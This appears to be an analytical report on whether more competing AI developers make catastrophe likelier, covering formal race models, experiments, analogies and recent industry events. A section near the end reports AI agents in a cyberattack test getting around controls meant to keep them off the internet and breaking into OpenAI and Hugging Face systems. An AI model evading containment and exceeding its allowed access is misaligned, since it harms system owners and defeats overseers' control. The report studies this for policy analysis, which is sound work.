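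If rivalry had ended civilisation, no one would be left to study the record, which therefore cannot contain such a case, however dangerous rivalry has been. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our survival about the risks we have run. The question hardly matters for most of European history, because no state had the means to destroy everyone, but it matters more after 1945, when states began to build nuclear arsenals. The limited power of earlier weapons is also a reason not to expect the same results from more powerful technology.

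Close calls, such as those of the Cold War, are better evidence, because survivors can count them.

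## What do formal models say about the number of developers?

Researchers can use formal models to study a race that kills everyone, which the historical record cannot contain. They use equations to describe what each developer wants and what it can do, then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices that no developer would want to change if the others kept theirs the same. They can also add a developer while keeping everything else the same, which never happens in historical cases.

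In most of these models, adding developers makes a catastrophe more likely. The weight this result deserves depends on how well the models' assumptions fit AI, especially their assumptions about a developer with no rivals.

### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

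- Its *capability*, *c*, is its skill at building AI. This is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- Its *safety level*, *s*, is how many precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). The team chooses this itself.
- Its *enmity*, *e*, is how much it would mind a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Differences in skill usually decide the race when *µ* is large, but a team can win by skipping precautions when *µ* is small.

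Consider first the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is that its own AI becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins. The gain and the cost balance when

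*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or when *s* reaches its maximum of 1. More rivals make a team less careful because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions matter. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity among those five cuts it to 20%.

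### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With the same values of *µ* and *e*, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

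Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when it is close. If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to drop enough precautions to stay ahead of the second most capable team. Its safety level is the gap between the two teams' capabilities divided by *e*. If the two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

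Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If skill matters much more than corner-cutting (*µ* = 5) and enmity is moderate (*e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. But if the same teams knew one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from about 10% with two teams to 22% with five.

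The result about information also depends on the extreme assumption that the team with even the slightest lead is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between two rivals in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, rivals that learn they are close cut more corners, while rivals that learn they are far apart compete less. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than each side knowing just its own only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In less decisive races, openness can make both sides safer.

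Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side relies on the other to be careful. Their model has only two players, but more developers would mean more losers whose systems could do harm.

The danger also depends on the kind of rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology. In the model, a state that is behind does not deploy unless it catches up, provided that the two states are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable. Another developer may therefore add little danger if it is weak or fairly friendly.

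The leading American companies know from public tests that they are close in capability, which encourages them to cut corners, but they know less about one another's unreleased models. These results imply that telling them more about those models could make the race worse if a small lead would be decisive.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe.

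If an industry's fixed pool of chips and researchers is split among more companies, they devote a larger share of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Much as with Armstrong's teams, this happens because a company's safety work makes AGI safer only if that company builds it first, which is less likely the more rivals it has.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the company that does it, yet all the companies keep racing.

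A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a catastrophe would cost every company 100, whoever caused it, and that being first with a safe AGI is worth 20. If AGI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the winner can expect

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4

All the companies would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while a rival builds it gets none of the benefit and still faces the catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −20. Racing gives it a chance of winning, and the winner's expected payoff is −4. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may help explain why some AI executives spend billions of dollars on a technology they warn could cause a catastrophe.

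*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision of when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. In this model, even a catastrophe ten times as bad would not slow anyone down. That conclusion seems too strong if a developer can reduce the total danger through its own caution, since it then has some reason to slow down, though perhaps not enough.

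The critical number also affects whether governments should limit companies' resources. Giving each company more chips and staff always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the danger when there are few companies, because they can do more safety work, but increases it when there are many. A limit on chips could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few developers.

The effect of an additional developer also depends on which developer it is, not just on how many there are. According to UChicago Harris, the model suggests that a government project designed to put safety first could make the race safer, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private rivals to be more careful.

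### When would a developer accept a month's delay?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safer a one-month delay would have to make the world for a racing developer to accept it. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

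Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75% chance. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have.

The condition for accepting a delay uses these symbols:

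- *N* is the number of developers.
- *V* is how much cumulative hazard would fall if every developer took one more month.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth when it comes a month later.
- *P* is the prize for becoming the commercial leader.
- *B* is what each developer's business is worth even if it does not win the prize.
- *k* measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^*k*.

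Imagine that all the developers are level and one of them considers waiting a month. Because it controls only one of *N* projects, its delay reduces the total hazard by *V*/*N*. Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs it *r*. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, from 1/*N*, at a rate of *k* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*) per month. Multiplying this by *P*, and dividing by the developer's expected stake of *P*/*N* + *B*, gives the loss as a fraction of that stake:

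*k*(*N* − 1)*P* / [*N*(*P* + *NB*)]

The developer accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the condition

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*P* / (*P* + *NB*)

If a common rule makes all developers wait the month, none falls behind the others, and they count the whole reduction in hazard, so they accept the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

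Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *k* at 0.075 and *P* at three times *B*. A developer that is a year ahead of a rival then has about 2.5 times its rival's chance of winning. The right-hand side of the condition becomes:

- Two developers: 0.5% + 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0%
- Three developers: 0.75% + 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3%
- Four developers: 1% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6%

The 8.3% means that each of three racing developers would reject a month's delay unless it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. That reduction would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. Under a common rule, a month's delay would be acceptable even if it reduced cumulative hazard by only a thirtieth as much.

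Gan then calculates how fast the developers would go:

| | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

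A fifth developer changes nothing, because four already spend as much on capability research as the model allows.

Gan took the figures for three developers, including the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose *k* to produce that result. The model's probabilities are therefore not forecasts. They can show how the danger might change if a developer joined or left, but not whether it starts at 75%.

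The results depend heavily on the starting chance of catastrophe. If three racing developers face a 25% chance, the reduction in risk they demand for a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of *k* can reproduce the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those estimates do not assume development at full speed. The model also fails to reproduce the race if the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months.

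### Do more developers have to race harder?

The main version of the model assumes that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. Adding a developer therefore makes each one responsible for a smaller share of that hazard, which is partly why they all speed up.

Gan also tried a version in which each developer brings a fixed amount of hazard of its own. This is closer to a world in which every additional developer is another independent chance of disaster. With three developers as the starting point, the condition becomes

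*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3*k*(1 − 1/*N*)*P* / (*P* + *NB*)

With the same values as before, the right-hand side is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, more rivals make each developer slightly more willing to wait, because each has a smaller chance at the prize and gains less from a small lead. The total danger still rises with each added developer in the cases he calculated, from one to five, because more projects could go wrong.

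So adding developers can make the world more dangerous even if none of them becomes more reckless. A smaller reward for speed should help if the danger comes from each developer racing harder, but if it comes from the number of developers taking separate risks, each one has to become safer.

### Number, reward and rules in the same model

An advantage of Gan's model is that it can change the number of developers, the reward for being first, and the rules separately. Starting with three racing developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe:

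- Removing one developer lowers the chance to 53%.
- Halving *k*, so that a head start helps less, lowers it to 49%.
- Awarding the prize without regard to speed lowers it to 12%.
- Imposing a common rule on speed lowers it to 6%.

On these figures, making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk far more than removing a competitor does. But both the prize and the shared danger contribute to the race, and the share due to each depends on which is removed first. If each developer still competed for the prize but had to count all the danger its own research created, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the race starts at a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for only 44%.

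A rule's effect also depends on what it covers. In Gan's model, when every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe fell to 54%, compared with 4% when a common rule also limited their speed. Gan expects the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 to do little to slow development, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

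### What if every developer published its findings?

Gan finds that developers could stop the race without limiting speed directly if they all published their findings about capabilities as soon as they made them. Everyone would then work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead, so being faster would no longer help a developer win the prize.

Publication would also change how a developer weighs danger. A developer that speeds up while working separately gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only 1/*N* of the added hazard. If developers share a frontier, each developer's research contributes 1/*N* of everyone's progress and 1/*N* of everyone's hazard. The two fractions cancel, leaving *V* = *r*, the same condition as under a common rule, so the developers would slow to the same pace without being ordered to.

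This requires publication to be complete and immediate. If developers publish after a delay, each has a head start for as long as the delay lasts. If they keep some research secret, they have a reason to speed that part up. Foreign rivals could also use the findings without publishing their own, which the model leaves out. Publication would also have to be enforced, since a developer that hid an important result could gain a lead over everyone who had been open.

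The model also leaves out the danger that criminals might use the published findings to build dangerous systems of their own, because it covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Publishing could slow the race and still make misuse more likely.

This result is consistent with the one about information, because the two models differ in whether a developer can get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know they are level take no precautions, because skipping them is a way to get ahead. Under complete publication, developers are always level and have no reason to hurry, because none of them can get ahead. Partial openness might therefore be worse than either complete openness or complete secrecy, because it could bring rivals closer together while still letting one of them win.

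### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies hesitate. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies, each with an AI product that might be unsafe. Each company can release its product now, or test it first and perhaps release it later. Once a product is released, everyone learns whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the company withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows.

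Whether this produces a race depends partly on how similar the two products are. Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A company that releases an untested product then loses 0.10 on average. If tests catch every flaw, the two companies would earn the most in total by testing before release.

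But going first also secures a larger share of the later market, say 90%. This advantage matters only if both products are safe, because otherwise there is no later competition. If the products' flaws are unrelated, both are safe about 20% of the time, and the advantage is worth about 0.08. This is less than the expected loss, so a company would release early only if it expected its rival to do so. If the products always have the same flaws, both are safe 45% of the time, and the advantage is worth 0.18. Each company then releases early whatever the other does.

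Similarity between AI systems therefore not only weakens rivals' checks on one another but can also make them more likely to rush.

With less reliable tests, similarity can have the opposite effect. Suppose the products have the same flaws and a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first company to release keeps only 60% of the market. Each company does better by letting the other go first and watching what happens. Neither releases early, even though their combined profit would be 0.20 if at least one did and about 0.14 if both waited.

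Choi and colleagues call this *insufficient entry*, because the companies miss a chance to profit from what they would learn by releasing early. But when an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, society is often better off if neither company releases early.

The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. The model therefore supports competition mainly where harm is local.

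### How much does being first matter?

In the models with the worst predicted races, the winner gains a great deal and the others get much less. In Armstrong's model, the first team to succeed ends the race. Gan's model starts with a less extreme contest, and making it even less decisive sharply reduces the danger.

The public AI market has not worked like a winner-takes-all race so far, since the lead has changed hands within weeks. A lead might become more valuable once AI systems do most AI research, because a better system could help its owner build the next one faster. Choi and colleagues mention this possibility, along with the extra data a company gathers from its users and the trouble of switching to a competitor.

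*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how much a developer would gain by reaching AGI first. Even if every frontier system pursued the goals its makers intended, people could still misuse it, states could go to war over it, and AI could gradually take over human decisions. Being first would not remove these dangers. But developers act on what they expect to gain, so a race can be intense even if the prize turns out to be disappointing.

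The models also differ in what it means to add a developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more companies, which resembles undoing a merger. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power, as a new entrant would. We therefore can't use his two-developer case to predict exactly what would happen if two of three companies merged and pooled their chips. Gan's model also covers only one country's industry, so it leaves out how foreign developers would respond.

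### A single developer with no faults

As evidence about concentration, these models are weakest in their assumptions about a developer without rivals. In Armstrong's model, the only downside of precautions is that they slow a team down. A lone team has no competitors to beat, so it would take every precaution and never cause a disaster. In Gan's main model, setting *N* to 1 leaves only *V* ≥ *r*, so a single developer behaves exactly as several would under a common rule.

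A real monopoly might be less careful. Choi and colleagues show that even a company with no competitors can release a product too early if it pays for too little of the harm. Suppose a disaster would cost society 100 times the company's profit, and consumers would gain four times that profit from a safe product. The company's timing matches society's interests only if its liability is 100 / (1 + 4), or 20 times its profit. With less liability, it will sometimes release a product when further testing or no release would be better for society. A large enough disaster would require more liability than any company could pay.

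The models also leave out the danger that a developer without rivals would seize power, and the danger that many industries would come to depend on one system and fail together.

Gan's model omits some dangers of a single developer, but we can calculate how large they would have to be to cancel out its safety advantage. In the main case, a single developer has a 6% chance of catastrophe, compared with 53% for two that race. The single developer would be equally dangerous if it also had a separate 50% chance of seizing power or making some other fatal error that rivals would have prevented. If three racing developers face only a 25% chance of catastrophe, a separate chance of about 22% would be enough to make the single developer equally dangerous. Against several developers under an effective common rule, any extra danger would make the single developer the riskier option, because the two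 arrangements are equally safe in the model. The model doesn't cover whether rivals could agree on such a rule or enforce it, which is a question for models of mutual restraint.

The models also leave out error correction. In Armstrong's model, disasters come only from precautions that a team knowingly skipped, so unnoticed mistakes play no role. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at the same rate whether or not a developer has rivals. Developers in these models never find flaws in each other's systems or learn from each other's safety research.

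In Gan's sensitivity tests, if safety knowledge grew 50% faster, three racing developers would have a 59% chance of catastrophe, still above the 53% for two developers learning at the normal rate. If it grew twice as fast, the chance would fall to 44%, even though the three would race harder. A third developer could therefore make the world safer, but only if its presence sped up everyone's safety research by well over 50%. That condition is hard to meet, especially if the developers all use similar methods and overlook the same things.

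The case against adding developers is therefore strongest when the first to succeed wins a large prize, a failure would harm everyone, and rivals learn little from one another about safety. It also depends on developers weighing risks and rewards as rationally as the models assume. Experiments in which people race for a prize can test whether they take more risks when they have more rivals.

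## Do competitors take more risks in practice?

In most formal models, racing developers neglect safety because doing so benefits them. Real people and organisations sometimes do the same, depending on what they are competing for.

### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play the part of companies in a technology race. Each player faced one rival. In every round, both chose at the same moment between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points in the round itself:

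| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever had gone farther then won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

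share of the player's moves that were Unsafe × maximum risk

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback, however recklessly they had played.

These rules make a small amount of risk very attractive. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe in a single round, that player wins outright and gets 110.4 points. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe round brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player who switches gets about 99 points on average.

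Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. Instead, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and appetite for risk did not predict how often people played it. The first result may not be so surprising, since a narrow lead was worth the risk at either level.

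The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people played. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjusted for players' backgrounds and allowed for paired players influencing each other. The groups also played at different times, and about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

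The paper's main claims come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In such analyses, researchers look for patterns they did not predict, which makes them more likely to find some that arose by chance. The clearest pattern is that players matched their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. If AI developers behave the same way, one careless company could make others careless. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect, because each move in the game depends on everything that came before it.

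The claim in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. Some of them may have been ahead because they kept playing Unsafe.

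The experiment also did not vary the level of competition. Every player had exactly one rival and raced for the same prize, so the results cannot show whether people are less careful with a rival than when playing alone, or whether five players would take more risks than two. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. With AI, much of the harm could fall on people other than the developer, which would give a selfish developer even less reason to be careful.

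Fernández Domingos and Han review other experiments that varied the reward. They report that people in contests often take more risks when the winner gets most of the prize, or when they have little chance of winning. The results depend on details such as whether someone has just won or lost.

### The same race with AI players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share for people was 56%. Some races had three, four or five players, but adding players had no consistent effect.

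It is unclear how well the models understood what they were doing. In one test, a small Qwen model recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Small changes in the instructions also affected the results. With neutral instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading, but it did the opposite when the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk.

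Pham and colleagues also reconstructed the theoretical model that accompanied the human experiment. In that model, players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. The table compares its predictions, at its main settings, with what people did:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People responded much less to the size of the risk than the model's players did. Fernández Domingos and Han could make the model fit their results better only by adding a lot of random behaviour. This mismatch is a reason not to take the numbers from formal models of AI races too literally, although company executives with billions of dollars at stake may calculate more carefully than people playing online for £2.

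### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists compete for much larger rewards, because whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied this competition in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. The scores measure how carefully a team worked, regardless of how important the protein is.

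The two economists could not directly observe how much competition each team expected. They therefore predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Promising structures should attract more teams. Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th:

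- **Competition:** The promising structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, in which several teams work on the same structure at once. The rate for the less promising ones was about 6%.
- **Speed:** Teams took about two and a half months less to get from collecting their data to depositing a structure. The less promising structures took about 1.8 years.
- **Quality:** The promising structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to move a structure from the middle of the ranking into the bottom quarter.

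Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of the molecules, in case promising proteins are harder to work on, and the gap in quality was still about 0.6 standard deviations. When they instead compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was about 0.5, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

They also looked at structural-genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less to gain from being first. The link between promise and low quality was weaker in their work. If promising structures were lower in quality because they were harder to map, the link should have been just as strong for these groups.

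Finally, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition the researchers expected. Expecting a lot of competition led them to favour faster work and fewer quality checks. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but this experiment changed competition while holding the project constant, which was not possible with the archive data. Together, the results make a good case that racing lowers quality.

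Other teams later produced better versions of many poor structures, eventually recovering most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, and replicating a typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on these improvements since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Rushing was tolerable in structural biology because a poor structure mainly wastes other researchers' time, and someone can replace it.

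### Hospitals competing for patients

Competition seems to have made care safer in English hospitals. From 2006, reforms to the National Health Service gave patients more choice of hospital. The government fixed prices, so hospitals could not compete on price.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared how outcomes changed after reforms in hospitals with many potential competitors and in hospitals with few. Suppose death rates fell from 10% to 8% in hospitals with many competitors and from 10% to 9% in those with few. Better medicine could explain the 1-point fall that both groups shared, so this method attributes only the extra point to competition. Gaynor and colleagues found that competition saved lives without raising costs. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate study of the same reforms, also found that deaths from heart attacks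 fell faster in more competitive areas.

Researchers often use heart-attack deaths to measure hospital quality. Mordoh (2011) explains that these deaths are fairly common, easy to count and hard to hide, and that hospitals are less able to pick healthier patients in an emergency. But people having heart attacks rarely compare hospitals, so hospitals were not really competing for them. Researchers assume that competition for other patients improved hospitals as a whole, perhaps through better management. Economists still disagree about how competition affects health care in general.

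### Does the best competitor win, or the first?

Patients could judge a hospital's quality at least roughly, often with a doctor's advice. They also had a strong reason to care about it, because bad care would harm them. A hospital gained nothing by treating someone before its rivals did. The fixed prices acted as a common rule that kept hospitals from competing on price by cutting the quality of care.

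In structural biology, anyone could look up a structure's quality scores, but journals and colleagues still gave most of the credit to whoever finished first. Poor work mostly hurt later researchers, who had little say in who got the credit.

AI companies are in both situations at once:

| | Who rewards the competitor? | Can they judge quality? | Who suffers if it is poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | Yes, from public scores | Mostly later researchers |
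| English hospitals | Patients and their doctors | Roughly | Patients |
| Everyday reliability of AI | Customers | Often, by using the product | Mostly customers |
| Protection against AI disasters | Customers and investors | Barely | Everyone |

Competition should therefore make AI products more reliable in everyday use. But customers can't easily tell whether a company has thoroughly checked that its model won't help someone make a biological weapon. They also have little reason to pay more for this kind of safety, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Independent test results would make it easier to judge, but customers would still have little reason to pay for it.

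### Less time for testing

To know whether rivalry has made an AI company less careful, we would need to know what it would have done without rivals. We could, for example, compare how long it tests a model when a competitor is about to release something similar with how long it tests when no such release is near. But companies publish little about their testing, so most of the evidence comes from insiders' accounts.

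In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models for dangers. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for the newer o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". All three articles summarise the same newspaper story, so they do not corroborate one another.

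Rivalry is a likely cause of the cuts in testing time, since people close to the decision blamed it. Testing might also take less time because testers had learned from GPT-4. It was much more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, so its testers had to work out what to look for, and later testers could build on their methods or automate them. But that would not explain why people involved said the tests had also become less thorough. It is hard to say how long the tests would have been without rivalry. The news story about the cuts is also more than a year and a half old.

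### Late and missing safety reports

AI companies usually publish a report on a new model's risks and the tests they ran. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, but did not publish a report until several weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing one.

Competition gives a company a reason to release a finished product without waiting for staff to write a report. But both companies could also point to gaps in their own policies. Google had labelled its release experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. No binding rule specified which releases needed a report, so a company without competitors might also have released its product without waiting for one.

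Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They add that there is still little evidence about what prevents companies from keeping such promises in full. To the extent that companies under similar competitive pressure fall short in different ways, their managers' priorities probably matter as well as rivalry.

### The pace of releases in late 2026

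By late 2026 the leading companies were releasing models quickly. Google released four in seven weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra before December.

A race would lead to frequent releases, but AI is also speeding up its own development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents produce more than three days' worth of research for every day that its human researchers work. A company with the same agents and no rivals would also make faster progress, although it would have less reason to release every improvement immediately. Frequent releases are not necessarily more dangerous, since developers can learn from each one.

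It is hard to tell whether OpenAI cut any corners in releasing GPT-6 Astra, let alone whether it did so because of competition. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI released it only weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The version of OpenAI's safety framework that Bengio and colleagues summarised in February 2026 required the company to halt further development after a critical rating until its safeguards met a specified standard. OpenAI may have met that standard before the release. But Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because so little information is public.

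Some insiders do blame the race for risk-taking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. His warning is somewhat more credible because it goes against his employer's short-term commercial interests.

However, AI companies can also use the race as an excuse to shift responsibility onto their rivals. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Those audits would presumably have applied to OpenAI's American rivals too, so the fear of falling behind them does not explain its opposition very well. OpenAI might have worried about foreign competitors or disliked regulation.

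### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of these events is also the hardest to blame on competition. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in happened in July 2026, during routine tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI describes this as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to complete the tests.

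The break-in happened during a safety test, so OpenAI was not skipping one to save time. A developer without rivals would also need to test how dangerous its models were, and it could make the same mistake.

Haste may still have contributed. In May, the agents had already used OpenAI's internal software to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised the same software, causing an outage. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A company in less of a hurry might have stopped the tests after the outage, or put similar safeguards on its research systems sooner.

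But the staff may not have understood what the earlier incidents meant, because they had little experience of agents behaving this way. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the break-in, so it was able to slow down somewhat despite the race. To find out whether competition played a part, investigators would need to know what the staff understood in early July, whether anyone proposed stopping the tests, and what reasons managers gave for continuing.

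## Do safety practices spread between rivals?

A safety practice protects the world better if a company's rivals adopt it too. A *safety norm* is a practice that developers have come to expect of one another, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. Competitors and even enemies sometimes have good reasons to make one another safer.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, including bombs on allied aircraft that might be guarded by a single American sentry. Members of Congress who saw this worried that someone could use a weapon without the president's permission. American laboratories then developed the *permissive action link*, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American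 forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

The United States also told the Soviet Union about the locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviets would install something similar.

An unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States benefited if Soviet weapons had locks. Sharing the idea gave away little, because a lock does not make a missile more accurate or powerful. Soviet leaders wanted to ensure that no officer could start a war without their approval. Once they had heard the idea, they could design their own locks, so they did not have to trust American equipment.

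The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own. We do not know how much the American disclosure influenced that decision, since Soviet leaders already kept tight control over their weapons.

A military can also install locks and not use them. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that until 1977 the air force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this.

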